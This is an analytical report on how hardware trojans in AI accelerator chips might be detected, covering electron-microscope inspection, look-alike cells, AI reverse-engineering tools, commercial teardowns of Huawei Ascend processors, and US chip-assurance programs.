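These figures exclude sample preparation and don't allow for the much smaller features of a current accelerator, which need smaller pixels. If each pixel had to be half as wide as in the 28 nm run, there would be four times as many pixels, and the 30,000 hours would become about 120,000.

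Scan time also depends on the time spent on each pixel. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists settings from 3.2 to 32 microseconds per pixel. If each pixel is 10 nm wide (an assumed value), an 814 mm² die has about 8 trillion pixels. Scanning it would take about 7,200 hours at the fast setting and 72,000 at the slow one, not counting the overlap between images. Faster scans are noisier, so a laboratory that saves microscope time this way may miss changes and get more false alarms.

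Better equipment would ease some of these problems. Steffen Becker, one of the project's leaders, points out that some electron microscopes are built specifically for imaging chips, and that a clean room would keep off the dust. A laboratory can also divide the work, because a fleet-wide trojan is in every chip of the model. Thirty microscopes, each scanning a different thirtieth of the die on its own specimen, would finish the 30,000 hours of work in about six weeks. The thirty chips would cost about $750,000 at the average Hopper price, and broken ones would work too.

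Extra chips also help with false alarms, because a fleet-wide trojan is in the same place on every chip, while dust rarely lands in the same place twice. The laboratory could open a second chip and photograph only the flagged cells. That would clear up the alarms caused by dust, but probably not those caused by two cells that look similar.

Few universities have thirty suitable microscopes. A laboratory that could spare one microscope for 2,000 hours a year would cover about 7% of the die in a year, even at the 28 nm rate, so s in the exposure model would be about 0.07 for that year. Starting with the most sensitive parts of the chip would help only if the laboratory knew where they were and the attacker had put the trojan there.

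### Cells that look alike from the back

The three misses at 28 nm could have happened because the images were too poor, which a better microscope would fix, or because the cells themselves were too similar. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the published images to find out which.

They represented each cell by the positions of its vias. For every type of cell on a chip, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority. This removes most of the noise, because a speck on one example is unlikely to be on the others. They then compared cell types that have the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the number of vias that coincide divided by the number of distinct via positions across the two cells, so a score of 1 means identical patterns.

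To search for trojans, the researchers switched from checking whether a cell looked odd to checking whether it fitted another type better than the one named in the layout file. Noise tends to make a cell fit every type worse, so noise is less likely to cause a false alarm under this rule.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two types | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
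| Score of the closest pair | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed, old method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells missed, new method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms, old method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three missed before, using the same imperfect images. At 28 nm it also cut false alarms by almost three quarters. The same reduction in the accelerator extrapolation would leave about 90,000 alarms instead of 300,000, if the number for added cells stayed the same. According to the paper's text, false alarms fell at three of the four generations, but its table shows a reduction only at 90 and 28 nm. At 65 nm, the program misclassified bright artifacts as vias thousands of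 times. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together because they fail for different reasons.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Finding the vias on the 28 nm chip took 20 hours on a laptop. At the same rate, an 814 mm² die would take about 17,000 hours, or about a week on a hundred such laptops.

The similarity scores are less reassuring. Moos picked his replacements at random, and most pairs of cells look quite different, but an attacker who knows how laboratories inspect chips would choose a replacement that looks like the original. At every generation, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that are identical or nearly identical from the back. Most are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. To test how well the program could tell such pairs apart, the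 researchers checked every cell of one type as if the layout file listed it as the other. For the five identical pairs at 28 nm, the program missed a large share of these simulated exchanges. Even at 65 nm, where no two patterns matched exactly, it missed about half for two of the ten closest pairs.

To show that the problem matters in practice, Dorschel and colleagues also designed a processor with a working backdoor made only from look-alike cells, but they did not manufacture it.

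This is a shared blind spot, because if two cells have identical via patterns, a sharper image of those patterns won't help distinguish them. Dorschel and colleagues limit the claim to the published images, however, and some of the pairs with a score of 1 show slight structural differences that a better instrument might make usable. They expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, but the evidence for that is thin. They had only one cell library per generation, and average similarity hardly changed between 90 and 40 nm, so the increase comes entirely from the 28 nm library.

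The blind spot is smaller than it sounds, for two reasons. First, according to Dorschel and colleagues, a trojan that waits for a rare trigger would need many more substitutions than a simple one, and each substitution gives the inspector another chance to notice something. Second, an inspector with the layout file knows the position of every cell that belongs to one of the five identical pairs, and could apply a slower and more expensive method to those cells alone. The nine cell types in these pairs account for only about 9,600 of the nearly 1.5 million cells on the 28 nm chip. At the same density, though, an accelerator-sized die would have about 8 million cells of these types, which is far too many to check by hand.

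### Which methods could close the gap

Some look-alike cells can be told apart from the front by removing all the metal layers except the lowest, where their internal wiring differs. For other pairs, including the most similar one at 90 nm, the contacts are in the same places and the lowest metal layer would show little or no difference. Preparing a chip this way is also harder because it involves more kinds of material.

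A second option is to image the doping. Two transistors with the same outline can behave differently if their doping differs, and an ordinary SEM comparison could miss the change. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 paper in which Sugawara and others showed that electron microscopy can reveal differences in doping. The technique could expose dopant-level trojans and distinguish some of the look-alike cells. But Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good dopant images of an entire die to be costly and difficult to obtain, so they recommend the technique as an extra check for chips that justify the expense.

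Electrical tests and power measurements don't depend on how a cell looks, so they can detect trojans that leave its appearance unchanged, although they can still miss a small trojan with a rare trigger. X-ray imaging leaves the chip intact, but so far it needs a particle accelerator to show fine detail.

Dorschel and colleagues favor a defense applied before manufacturing. A designer can compare all the cells in a foundry's library once, identify the look-alikes, and tell the design software not to use them. For the 28 nm processor in their demonstration, excluding the nine types increased the area by 0.013%, the power by 0.022% and the signal delays by 0.047%. The attacker could still take those cells from the foundry's library, but no cells in the design would look like them, so a substitution would be visible. The researchers also ask foundries to create libraries in which no two cells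 share a via pattern, and ask designers to use authentication and access controls to protect their files on the way to the foundry.

The overhead figures come from a small processor running at 50 MHz, and the overhead might be higher for a chip designed for maximum speed. The defense also does not protect accelerators already in service.

### When there is no trustworthy layout file

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design had no trojan when it left the designer, as did Dorschel and colleagues. A trojan already in the design would be in both the file and the chip, so the two would match and the laboratory may give the chip a clean report. The laboratory also needs the designer's own copy of the file, because a copy from the foundry could include changes made there.

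Most university laboratories would not have the design file for a commercial accelerator. The University of Florida lecture describes comparing the suspect chip with a trusted one, but if the trojan is in every chip of that model, there is no clean one to use. Much of an accelerator's die consists of copies of the same core, so a laboratory could compare those copies with each other. This would expose a change made to only one copy, but not a change made to the core before the designer copied it.

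The remaining route is to reconstruct the circuit from the silicon. The result is a netlist, a list of all the logic gates and the connections between them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describe the work in five steps:

1. Remove the package, then expose the die one layer at a time.
2. Photograph each layer with an SEM.
3. Stitch the images of each layer together and align the layers.
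4. Identify the wires, vias and transistors in the images.
5. Work out which gates the transistors form and trace the connections.

Extracting a netlist takes much more work than comparing the chip with its layout file, which requires only the bottom layer. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If polishing removes part of a layer, the wires in that part will be missing from the image, and their connections will be missing from the netlist. Perfect results require several specimens of the same chip, and, according to the review, manual correction is unavoidable in practice. Sample preparation and imaging equipment can cost millions of dollars.

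Published research also barely covers the manufacturing generations used for current accelerators. Most of the papers that name a generation deal with chips between 180 and 28 nm, which the industry introduced from 1999 to 2010. Only four deal with chips at 22 nm or below, whose transistors are thin upright fins, and none deals with the newest type of transistor, which foundries introduced around 2022. These counts may understate what is possible, because another 39 papers don't disclose the generation and government or industrial laboratories may have capabilities they haven't published.

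The papers are also hard to build on. Only 30 of them came with published tools, images or other materials, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results for just seven. Researchers rarely publish SEM images of commercial chips, often for legal reasons. The Bochum data are an exception, and they made the reanalysis by Dorschel and colleagues possible.

Even with a perfect netlist, an expert would have to spend time working out what each unexplained block is for. AI has changed this part of the work the most.

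### AI tools that read images of silicon

AI tools for chip inspection start either from photographs of the finished chip or from a design that is already in digital form and does not come from the finished chip.

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent work on images. It adapts an image model from Meta to trace metal wires. Earlier programs usually needed new training or new settings for every chip. The team used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with features from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They trained the model on seven of the chips and tested it on all 14. It made errors on 0.72% of the wires on the chips used in training and 5.53% on the other seven. The best earlier method the team could reproduce had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25%. A final version of the model, trained on all 14 chips, had an error rate of 0.62%.

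An error here is one that changes the circuit, such as joining two separate wires or breaking one in two. An error rate of 0.62% means 6,200 errors per million wires, and the rate for unfamiliar chips would mean about 55,000. A laboratory's first accelerator would be an unfamiliar chip, with features smaller than any in the training data. The tool also traces only wires, so other software has to identify the vias and transistors.

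Faster software would not speed up the whole inspection much. Gehrmann and colleagues note that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months, so they consider even the 69 hours of training insignificant. Their tool mainly saves the labor of marking up images by hand for each new chip.

The shortage of images limits further progress. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) explores a way for laboratories to train a shared model without sharing their images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses artificial images instead. Both could help more laboratories inspect chips, which would raise n in the exposure model, but laboratories using the same model would also make the same mistakes.

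### AI tools that read designs

Progress has been faster where the circuit is already in digital form. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small circuit of 2,072 cells with eight planted defects. The agents received a netlist in one version of the task and a layout file with the internal names removed in another. The agent based on GPT-6.1-sol wrote its own program to extract the netlist from the layout and passed two of four valid runs, compared with three of five when it started from the netlist. The typical run took 37 minutes from the layout and 25 from the netlist. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5.5 took under ten minutes to reconstruct the design of a small AI accelerator block, with about 1,900 gates, from its 7 nm layout file. The result matched the original throughout more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

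The agents started from clean files, with no dust, torn layers or blurred vias. For the defect search they also had a full specification and knew that there were eight defects, whereas a laboratory examining a bought accelerator would have neither. They were not thorough enough to certify a circuit as clean. Of the 29 valid runs that failed, 26 missed at least one of the hidden faulty versions used for grading. The AI provider's safety filter also stopped seven of the 44 GPT-6.1-sol runs on this task, presumably because searching a chip for weaknesses resembles preparing an attack.

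*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system for the next step, turning a netlist into code that an engineer can read. The system divides the netlist into small groups of related logic, gives each group to a separate agent, and uses a mathematical checker to prove that the rewritten code behaves exactly like the original gates. It succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, the median cost was below one dollar.

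The largest circuit that Efe and colleagues' system recovered had about 20,800 gates. At four transistors per gate, an H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates, about a million times as many. That ratio overstates the difficulty, because much of a real accelerator is memory or repeated cores, and the system can work on many small, independent pieces in parallel. Efe and colleagues present the method as an attack, because readable code would help someone insert a trojan. The method could also reduce the years of expert work an inspector needs to understand a netlist.

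Neither system removes the blind spot that Dorschel and colleagues found. The method of Efe and colleagues depends on knowing the function of every gate, and it could not prove that it had recovered the original design when the researchers disguised what some gates do. A look-alike cell has a similar effect. If the inspector records an inverter as a buffer, the AI will explain the recorded circuit rather than the one on the chip.

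A third set of tools analyzes design code, the text that engineers write before software turns it into gates. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to locate trojans in this code. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* reports on PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri that flags trojans in code and explains why. The 97% comes from tests on standard collections of circuits, so it is weak evidence of how well PEARL would detect a new trojan in a much larger commercial design.

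*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about hardware security and can run checks on design code. Its best-known figure, 87.73%, is the share of correct factual claims in its answers to 40 questions, and does not measure how many trojans it finds. The only evidence on trojans is one demonstration on a small encryption block. The assistant identified seven storage elements that the block should not have needed, wrote a simulation that activated the trojan, and then proved that the block could leak its key. The sequence of checks is sensible, but the test was easy because one of the seven elements was named "trojan_armed".

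These code readers are most useful against trojans added during design, which a comparison with the layout file cannot find. A company such as Nvidia or Google could run them on every block it licenses from a supplier. They cannot detect a change made at the foundry, because it doesn't alter the code, and a university that has only bought the chip has no code to check.

*COVERT* (2026) addresses that buyer's situation, with no design files and no trusted chip for comparison, and calls reliable testing under those conditions a critical unmet need. It uses language models to write programs that provoke unusual events inside a processor, which might set off a hidden trigger. The method doesn't require a microscope, but it is for microprocessors and would have to be adapted before it could test an accelerator.

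## Commercial teardowns: what was found inside Huawei's Ascend processors

Commercial teardown firms try to answer easier questions than university researchers looking for trojans do. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a Huawei accelerator and found that TSMC had made its main die. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a license.

### Two years to identify the manufacturer

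Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators. The Ascend 910B had appeared in servers by 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), and the Chinese internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of them in 2023. Press reports wrongly named SMIC, a Chinese foundry, as the manufacturer, and the mistake persisted after the die was photographed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes die photographs by Kurnalsalts in which the 910B has fewer cores than the original 910, but still calls the 910B "allegedly" SMIC's work.

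According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor. TechInsights did not publish the result, and the public learned of it in October 2024 because people who knew about the teardown talked to Bloomberg. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that TSMC had also heard about the finding and told the US authorities. Huawei replied that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip."

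The die matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) cites an estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that TSMC made nearly three million matching dies, which likely ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying it. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to China. The department blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, and by April TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more. Chen's *Weekly news roundup* (2025) reports that Sophgo's orders at TSMC fell to zero that year.

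TSMC had the layout file for this die and manufactured millions of copies. Heim argued that the design alone should have stopped TSMC from making it for a Chinese company. Huawei appears to have used an intermediary to get the design past the foundry, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had called impossible for such a complex chip when the news broke. If so, this is a reason to doubt the assumption that somebody in the supply chain would notice a trojan. Under a US rule described by Morales (2026) in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, foundries must now check such orders more closely and can no longer rely on a customer's own account of how powerful a chip is.

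The next model, the Ascend 910C, took less time. TechInsights (2025) announced on August 25, 2025 that it had received one and had released its first analyses to subscribers. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public. The 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package and entered mass shipment earlier that year, according to a forum copy of the full article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer product. One sample had memory from Samsung and another had memory from SK Hynix, so an inspector who opened only one 910C could miss a trojan in the other supplier's memory.

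| Chip | In use by | Findings public | Origin of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | October 2024 | Main die from TSMC |
| Ascend 910C | Early to mid-2025 | October 2025 | Main dies from TSMC, memory from Samsung or SK Hynix |
| Kirin 9030 (phone processor) | Late 2025 | December 2025 | Main die from SMIC |

China retaliated six days after the 910C findings appeared. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The listing bars people and organizations in China from doing business with the firm, and China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that it specifically prohibits giving the firm data. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reports that the ministry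 accused the listed companies of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese firms. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists no end date for the ban.

In the exposure model, the threat of such a penalty could lower p, the chance that an inspector publishes. TechInsights still published its analysis of Huawei's Kirin 9030 two months later, but it is based outside China, and a firm with more business there might have decided differently.

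### How a teardown works

A second firm, the research company SemiAnalysis, also opened the Kirin 9030 and described its steps in detail. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) presents the first public teardown from the company's new laboratory. The Kirin is a phone processor, but the same basic steps apply to an accelerator.

The firm first buys the product. SemiAnalysis obtained more than one version of Huawei's Mate 80 phone and found that their packages differed. X-ray scans can show how the dies are stacked before anyone cuts into them. Analysts then separate the memory from the processor and look for part numbers, which is how they identified Samsung's memory. For memory from the Chinese maker CXMT, they estimated the die's size from X-ray images and compared its density with that of a known manufacturing process.

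Next they expose the processor die and photograph all of it. On the photograph, they outline the cores, caches and other large blocks and measure their areas. Then they cut thin slices from selected points and examine them with a transmission electron microscope, which sends an electron beam through each slice. Cuts in two perpendicular directions show the shape and spacing of the transistors and the wires above them.

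These measurements help identify the manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis measured standard cells 228 nm high in the Kirin, compared with 240 nm in a MediaTek phone chip that it opened as a reference for TSMC's N6 process. The spacing of the finest wires was 32.5 nm in the Kirin and about 40 nm in the MediaTek chip. An attacker would find it very hard to disguise such differences, because they recur everywhere on the die.

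When a client also wants to know how a particular circuit works, the analysts strip that part of the chip layer by layer and trace its connections. University researchers do the same to reconstruct a netlist, but over a much larger area.

### What clients pay for

TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* lists a report on the original Ascend 910 that covers its manufacturing process and cost, wiring layers and memory cell types. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* is for process engineers, chip designers, strategists and companies studying their competitors. Patent owners also buy such analyses. Private Equity Wire, reporting on the sale of a majority stake in TechInsights, describes reverse engineering as a way to prove that a product infringes a patent.

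A client can answer most of these questions from a small sample of the die. If the foundry uses the same cell height throughout a block, measuring a few cells is enough. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their measurements of the smallest features are approximate and come from "a handful of cuts". Their widest slice through the processor's wiring covered 4.59 micrometers, on a die that would be about 12 millimeters a side if square.

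A trojan could be far from all of those cuts. Suppose an analyst makes 20 cuts, each 5 micrometers long and 0.1 micrometers thick, at random places on an 814 mm² accelerator die. Suppose also that a trojan fills a square 10 micrometers on each side, which has room for about 10,000 transistors at the H100's average density. The chance that any cut touches the trojan is about one in 270,000. In practice, analysts choose their cuts to measure typical logic and memory, which gives them no better chance of hitting a trojan than choosing at random.

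A photograph can cover the whole die, but in much less detail. One of the smaller blocks that Ahmad and Wagner measured in their photographs is a 32-kibibyte memory array, which has about 1.6 million transistors if each bit takes six. They say that the photograph alone could not reveal any changes to the internal design of the Kirin's smallest processor cores. Such a photograph might show an extra block of several million transistors, but it would not show a few altered cells.

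### How many inspections this adds up to

The public record gives only a rough idea of how often firms open an accelerator. TechInsights' work on the original Ascend 910, the 910B and the 910C appeared over about 13 months. Counting reports would overstate the number of inspections, because one teardown can produce several reports. TechInsights sold separate analyses of the 910B's packaging and its dies, for example. Its catalog also mixes accelerators with other products, such as a cheap smartwatch.

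Less is public about teardowns of American accelerators. SemiAnalysis has earned money from teardowns of advanced data center chips, but the example it gives is an optical component from an unnamed "major TSMC customer." This doesn't show how often anyone has opened an Nvidia, AMD or Google accelerator. Clients have little reason to ask who made an Nvidia die, because TSMC's role is public, so they are more likely to pay for details of the packaging, memory and cost.

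*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) reports benchmarks of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, which were run without opening the chip. Benchmarks measure speed and would be unlikely to activate a trojan with a rare trigger.

A plausible guess is that commercial firms open a prominent accelerator two to five times a year during its first two years on the market, and less than once a year after that. Competition could raise that number. SemiAnalysis spent 18 months building its laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, to compete with TechInsights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026). Ahmad and Wagner say TechInsights had faced almost no credible competition for decades and had underinvested in equipment. They work for its rival, but if they are right about the competition, most commercial teardowns of advanced chips used to depend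 on one company's choices.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) and the SemiAnalysis report both attribute the Kirin 9030 to the same SMIC process. Each firm made its own measurements, so their agreement is stronger evidence of the manufacturer than either report alone. An error in one laboratory would probably have caused a disagreement.

The second firm's work adds much less to the chance of finding a trojan. Both firms measured the spacing of transistors and wires for customers who want to know how good the manufacturing process is. Neither had a commercial reason to check every cell, so both would probably miss a small trojan. SemiAnalysis also relied on Kurnal's photograph of the older Kirin 9020 instead of opening the chip itself. Two reports that use the same photograph count as only one inspection of that chip.

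The number of customers is an even worse guide to the number of inspections. TechInsights sells syndicated content, according to CVC (2022), one of its investors, so many clients buy the same analysis. If a hundred companies read one report, a reader might spot something odd in a picture, but none of them can see a part of the die that nobody imaged.

### What a teardown would reveal about a trojan

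The Ascend teardowns succeeded because the evidence was everywhere on the die, and because a competent analyst would look for it in any case. Most trojans would leave much less evidence:

| Change to the accelerator | Chance that a routine teardown reveals it |
|---|---|
| Main die from an unexpected foundry | High |
| Memory from an unexpected supplier | High, if the opened sample contains it |
| Extra die in the package | Fairly high |
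| Extra block of several million transistors | Low to moderate |
| A few altered cells | Close to zero |
| Altered doping | Close to zero |

Even an extra die might not arouse suspicion. The original Ascend 910 package contains two dummy dies, which are pieces of silicon with no circuit function, so an analyst would have to check that a die that looked blank really was.

Analysts do investigate things that look wrong. While examining the Kirin's graphics processor, the SemiAnalysis team found what looked like a strange type of logic cell, with three fins of one polarity and five of the other. They analyzed the chemical elements in the slice and realized they had cut into a memory block beside the logic. That pattern was unusual, but a trojan made from the foundry's normal standard cells would look like the logic around it, and a single slice would not show what the cells were connected to.

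Circuit extraction offers the best chance of finding such a trojan, because the analyst traces the connections. A generous assumption is that firms extract ten different blocks of an accelerator each year, each covering 0.1 mm², or about 10 million transistors. The earlier example gave a one-in-five chance of recognizing a trojan and an even chance of publishing convincing evidence. With those odds, this work would add about 0.00012 to the yearly exposure rate, or roughly one chance in 8,000 per year. That is less than a thousandth of the 0.2 rate assumed in the example.

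### Searching old images and samples

A teardown firm could go back to its archive years later, when it has better software or a reason to suspect a particular part of the chip. Old analyses do get reused. For example, TSMC related the dies in the 910C to those TechInsights had examined a year earlier. If a defector revealed a large hidden block in an accelerator, someone with a good photograph of the die could check the location the same day.

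An archive of ordinary teardowns would help much less with finding altered cells. A visible-light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200 nm, which is nearly the full height of a standard cell in the Kirin. The electron microscope images are sharp enough, but they cover only the places where somebody made a cut. Better software cannot recover details that the original image did not capture.

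An intact chip is more useful than an image of one. Grinding down a processor destroys layers that a later inspector might want to see, so the teardown firm needs to have kept a spare. While the accelerator is still on sale or available second-hand, a spare offers little advantage for finding a fleet-wide trojan, because inspectors can examine any other copy. A spare is more useful if the model is hard to obtain, or if the attacker has since removed the trojan from the masks. A chip with a dated purchase record could then prove that the trojan was in earlier production.

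Archived images are therefore likely to matter mostly after someone first discovers a trojan. Until then, anyone searching them would have no specific suspicion to guide the search. Software could do such a search cheaply if a firm had electron microscope images of a large part of the transistor layer, but a client who only wants to know a chip's manufacturing process and cost has no reason to pay for those images.

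## Government programs: chip assurance in the United States and China's questions to Nvidia

Governments sometimes pay for a chip to be searched for tampering, which teardown clients rarely do. Since 2004 the United States has run at least five chip security programs. Two still operate as of December 2026, and there is no public sign that either has opened a commercial accelerator made in Taiwan. In 2025 China's internet regulator raised the possibility that one of Nvidia's accelerators had backdoors, but it published no technical evidence.

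| US program | Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | Vet the companies that make custom military chips | Running |
| Joint Federated Assurance Center | Help the military find weaknesses in its hardware and software | Running |
| DARPA TRUST | Detect changes made to a chip in untrusted hands | Finished |
| DARPA IRIS | Work out what a chip does from limited information | Finished |
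| IARPA RAVEN | Image a whole modern chip quickly | Probably finished |

DARPA is the US military's advanced research agency, and IARPA is its counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

### The programs that still run

The Trusted Foundry program vets suppliers instead of opening finished chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which runs the program, accredits companies for design, mask making, manufacturing, packaging and testing. Under the rule quoted in DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the military must use an accredited supplier for any chip designed, made or adapted for a specific military purpose. The rule doesn't cover accelerators that the military buys off the shelf.

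The program's main foundry is GlobalFoundries, whose contract has yearly options through 2033, according to the Trusted Access Program Office. DMEA accredited a 12 nm process there in March 2023. It had no plan at the time to accredit anything more advanced, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). Leading accelerators use newer processes than 12 nm. Coleman, then chief scientist of the Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts who reviewed chip security for Congress.

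The panel concluded that Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets. The program assumes that a foundry's normal practices keep chips free from tampering, but doesn't verify that they do. Staff with security clearances handle the sensitive work, and the panel noted that nobody can prove these staff haven't interfered with it. Trusted Foundry may make trojans in custom military chips less likely, but it adds almost nothing to the exposure rate λ for accelerators.

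The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) comes closer to being an inspector. It is a network of military organizations, including the National Security Agency (NSA), whose laboratories look for vulnerabilities in chips. Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives it the purpose of ensuring that the hardware and software the military develops, buys and uses are free from intentional and unintentional vulnerabilities. That seems to cover an Nvidia GPU in a military data center.

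NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists 14 reports from July 2022 to August 2026, none of them about accelerators. Eight are about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. The two newest are about custom chips (ASICs). They describe 18 categories of threat and give the first of three planned sets of recommendations, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, a company that sells chip technology, points out that the guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. An accelerator has stacks of memory beside its main die, so it would be outside that scope even if the military had ordered it custom-made.

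JFAC's laboratories could be inspecting accelerators in secret, but probably not often, because Coleman's panel found in 2023 that JFAC lacked the resources to assess components for military programs. The staff of many of those programs didn't know what the laboratories could do.

The military is also developing a newer way to look for signs of tampering, using data that foundries already collect. An unexplained delay in processing a batch of wafers, for example, might mean that someone had a chance to alter it. A pilot project tried this with three custom chips at two foundries, but the effort left out off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of what the military buys. Such checks are also best at finding a batch that someone treated differently, so they are less suited to finding a trojan in the original masks, which would affect every batch in the same way.

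### DARPA's detection targets

DARPA started its TRUST program in 2006. *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007), a set of slides by a DARPA official, described Trusted Foundry as an interim measure, but it is still in place nineteen years later. Collins also warned that reverse engineering could not be relied on to find unwanted changes.

*Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes TRUST's three tasks. One was to detect changes made while engineers were designing a chip, another was to detect changes made at an untrusted foundry, and the third concerned FPGAs and the files that configure them. For the foundry task, teams had to strip a chip layer by layer and compare it with the layout file. The chips had features of 90 nm or smaller and at least nine layers. Each team could take apart only one chip, but someone looking for a fleet-wide trojan could take apart more.

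Collins thought the design task might be the hardest. Commercial design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification, but they generally don't check whether it does anything else.

DARPA scored the teams on individual transistors, and the 2007 slides show why with an example. A chip of a million transistors contains an adder of 2,048 transistors, two of which are malicious. One test finds one of the two and wrongly flags four good transistors elsewhere. Another test finds only that the adder doesn't work properly, so it flags all 2,048 transistors. The second test catches both malicious transistors but raises 2,046 false alarms, and the inspector still doesn't know which two are malicious.

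The program had three phases of one year each, according to DARPA's *TRUST*. Tatum (2015), in *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, lists the targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |
| Malicious transistors detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
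| Good transistors wrongly flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives a first-year detection target of 90% for the foundry task. The hours include human and machine time.

A team that met the final targets would examine about 420,000 transistors an hour. At that speed, examining an H100's 80 billion transistors would take about 22 years of continuous work and produce about 80,000 false alarms. Several teams could share the work, but an accelerator's features are far smaller than those the program started with.

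Wilt and colleagues also calculated that to show with 90% confidence that a method catches 90% of altered transistors, a team must find every altered transistor in a test chip that contains at least 21. They warn that different inspection techniques may miss the same alterations.

DARPA's program page describes the aims of TRUST but not whether anyone achieved them. Tatum, a student at the Air Force Institute of Technology, looked for weaknesses in the program's approach by comparing the intended and extracted netlists of small circuits. A netlist records what connects to what, so it can stay the same when the shape of a connection changes. After varying the length and width of the wire between two logic gates, Tatum concluded that the program did not effectively check for faults in such wires. The program also overlooked stray capacitance, which can make a chip fail. The circuits were very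 simple, and the experiments don't show how often the full set of TRUST tools would miss a trojan.

The next DARPA program, IRIS, addressed a problem closer to the one an outside buyer faces. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, teams had to work out a chip's function from limited specifications without destroying the chip, and estimate its reliability from a few samples. The University of Southern California was to supply about ten test designs over three years, according to USC Viterbi, its engineering school.

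One result of IRIS went into use in 2014, when the research institute SRI International gave a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, an advanced scanning optical microscope developed under the program, according to DARPA (2014). DARPA described the microscope as a tool for identifying counterfeit chips. Counterfeits are usually easier to detect than a few altered cells because they often differ from the real chip in many places.

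### Imaging a chip without removing its layers

IARPA's RAVEN program (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) had a target much closer to what an accelerator would require. Teams were to image every layer of one square centimeter of a 10 nm chip in less than 25 days. At that rate, imaging the whole main die of an H100 would take about 200 days. The program began around 2016 and has probably ended, since such programs usually last about five years. No public demonstration appears to have come close to the target speed.

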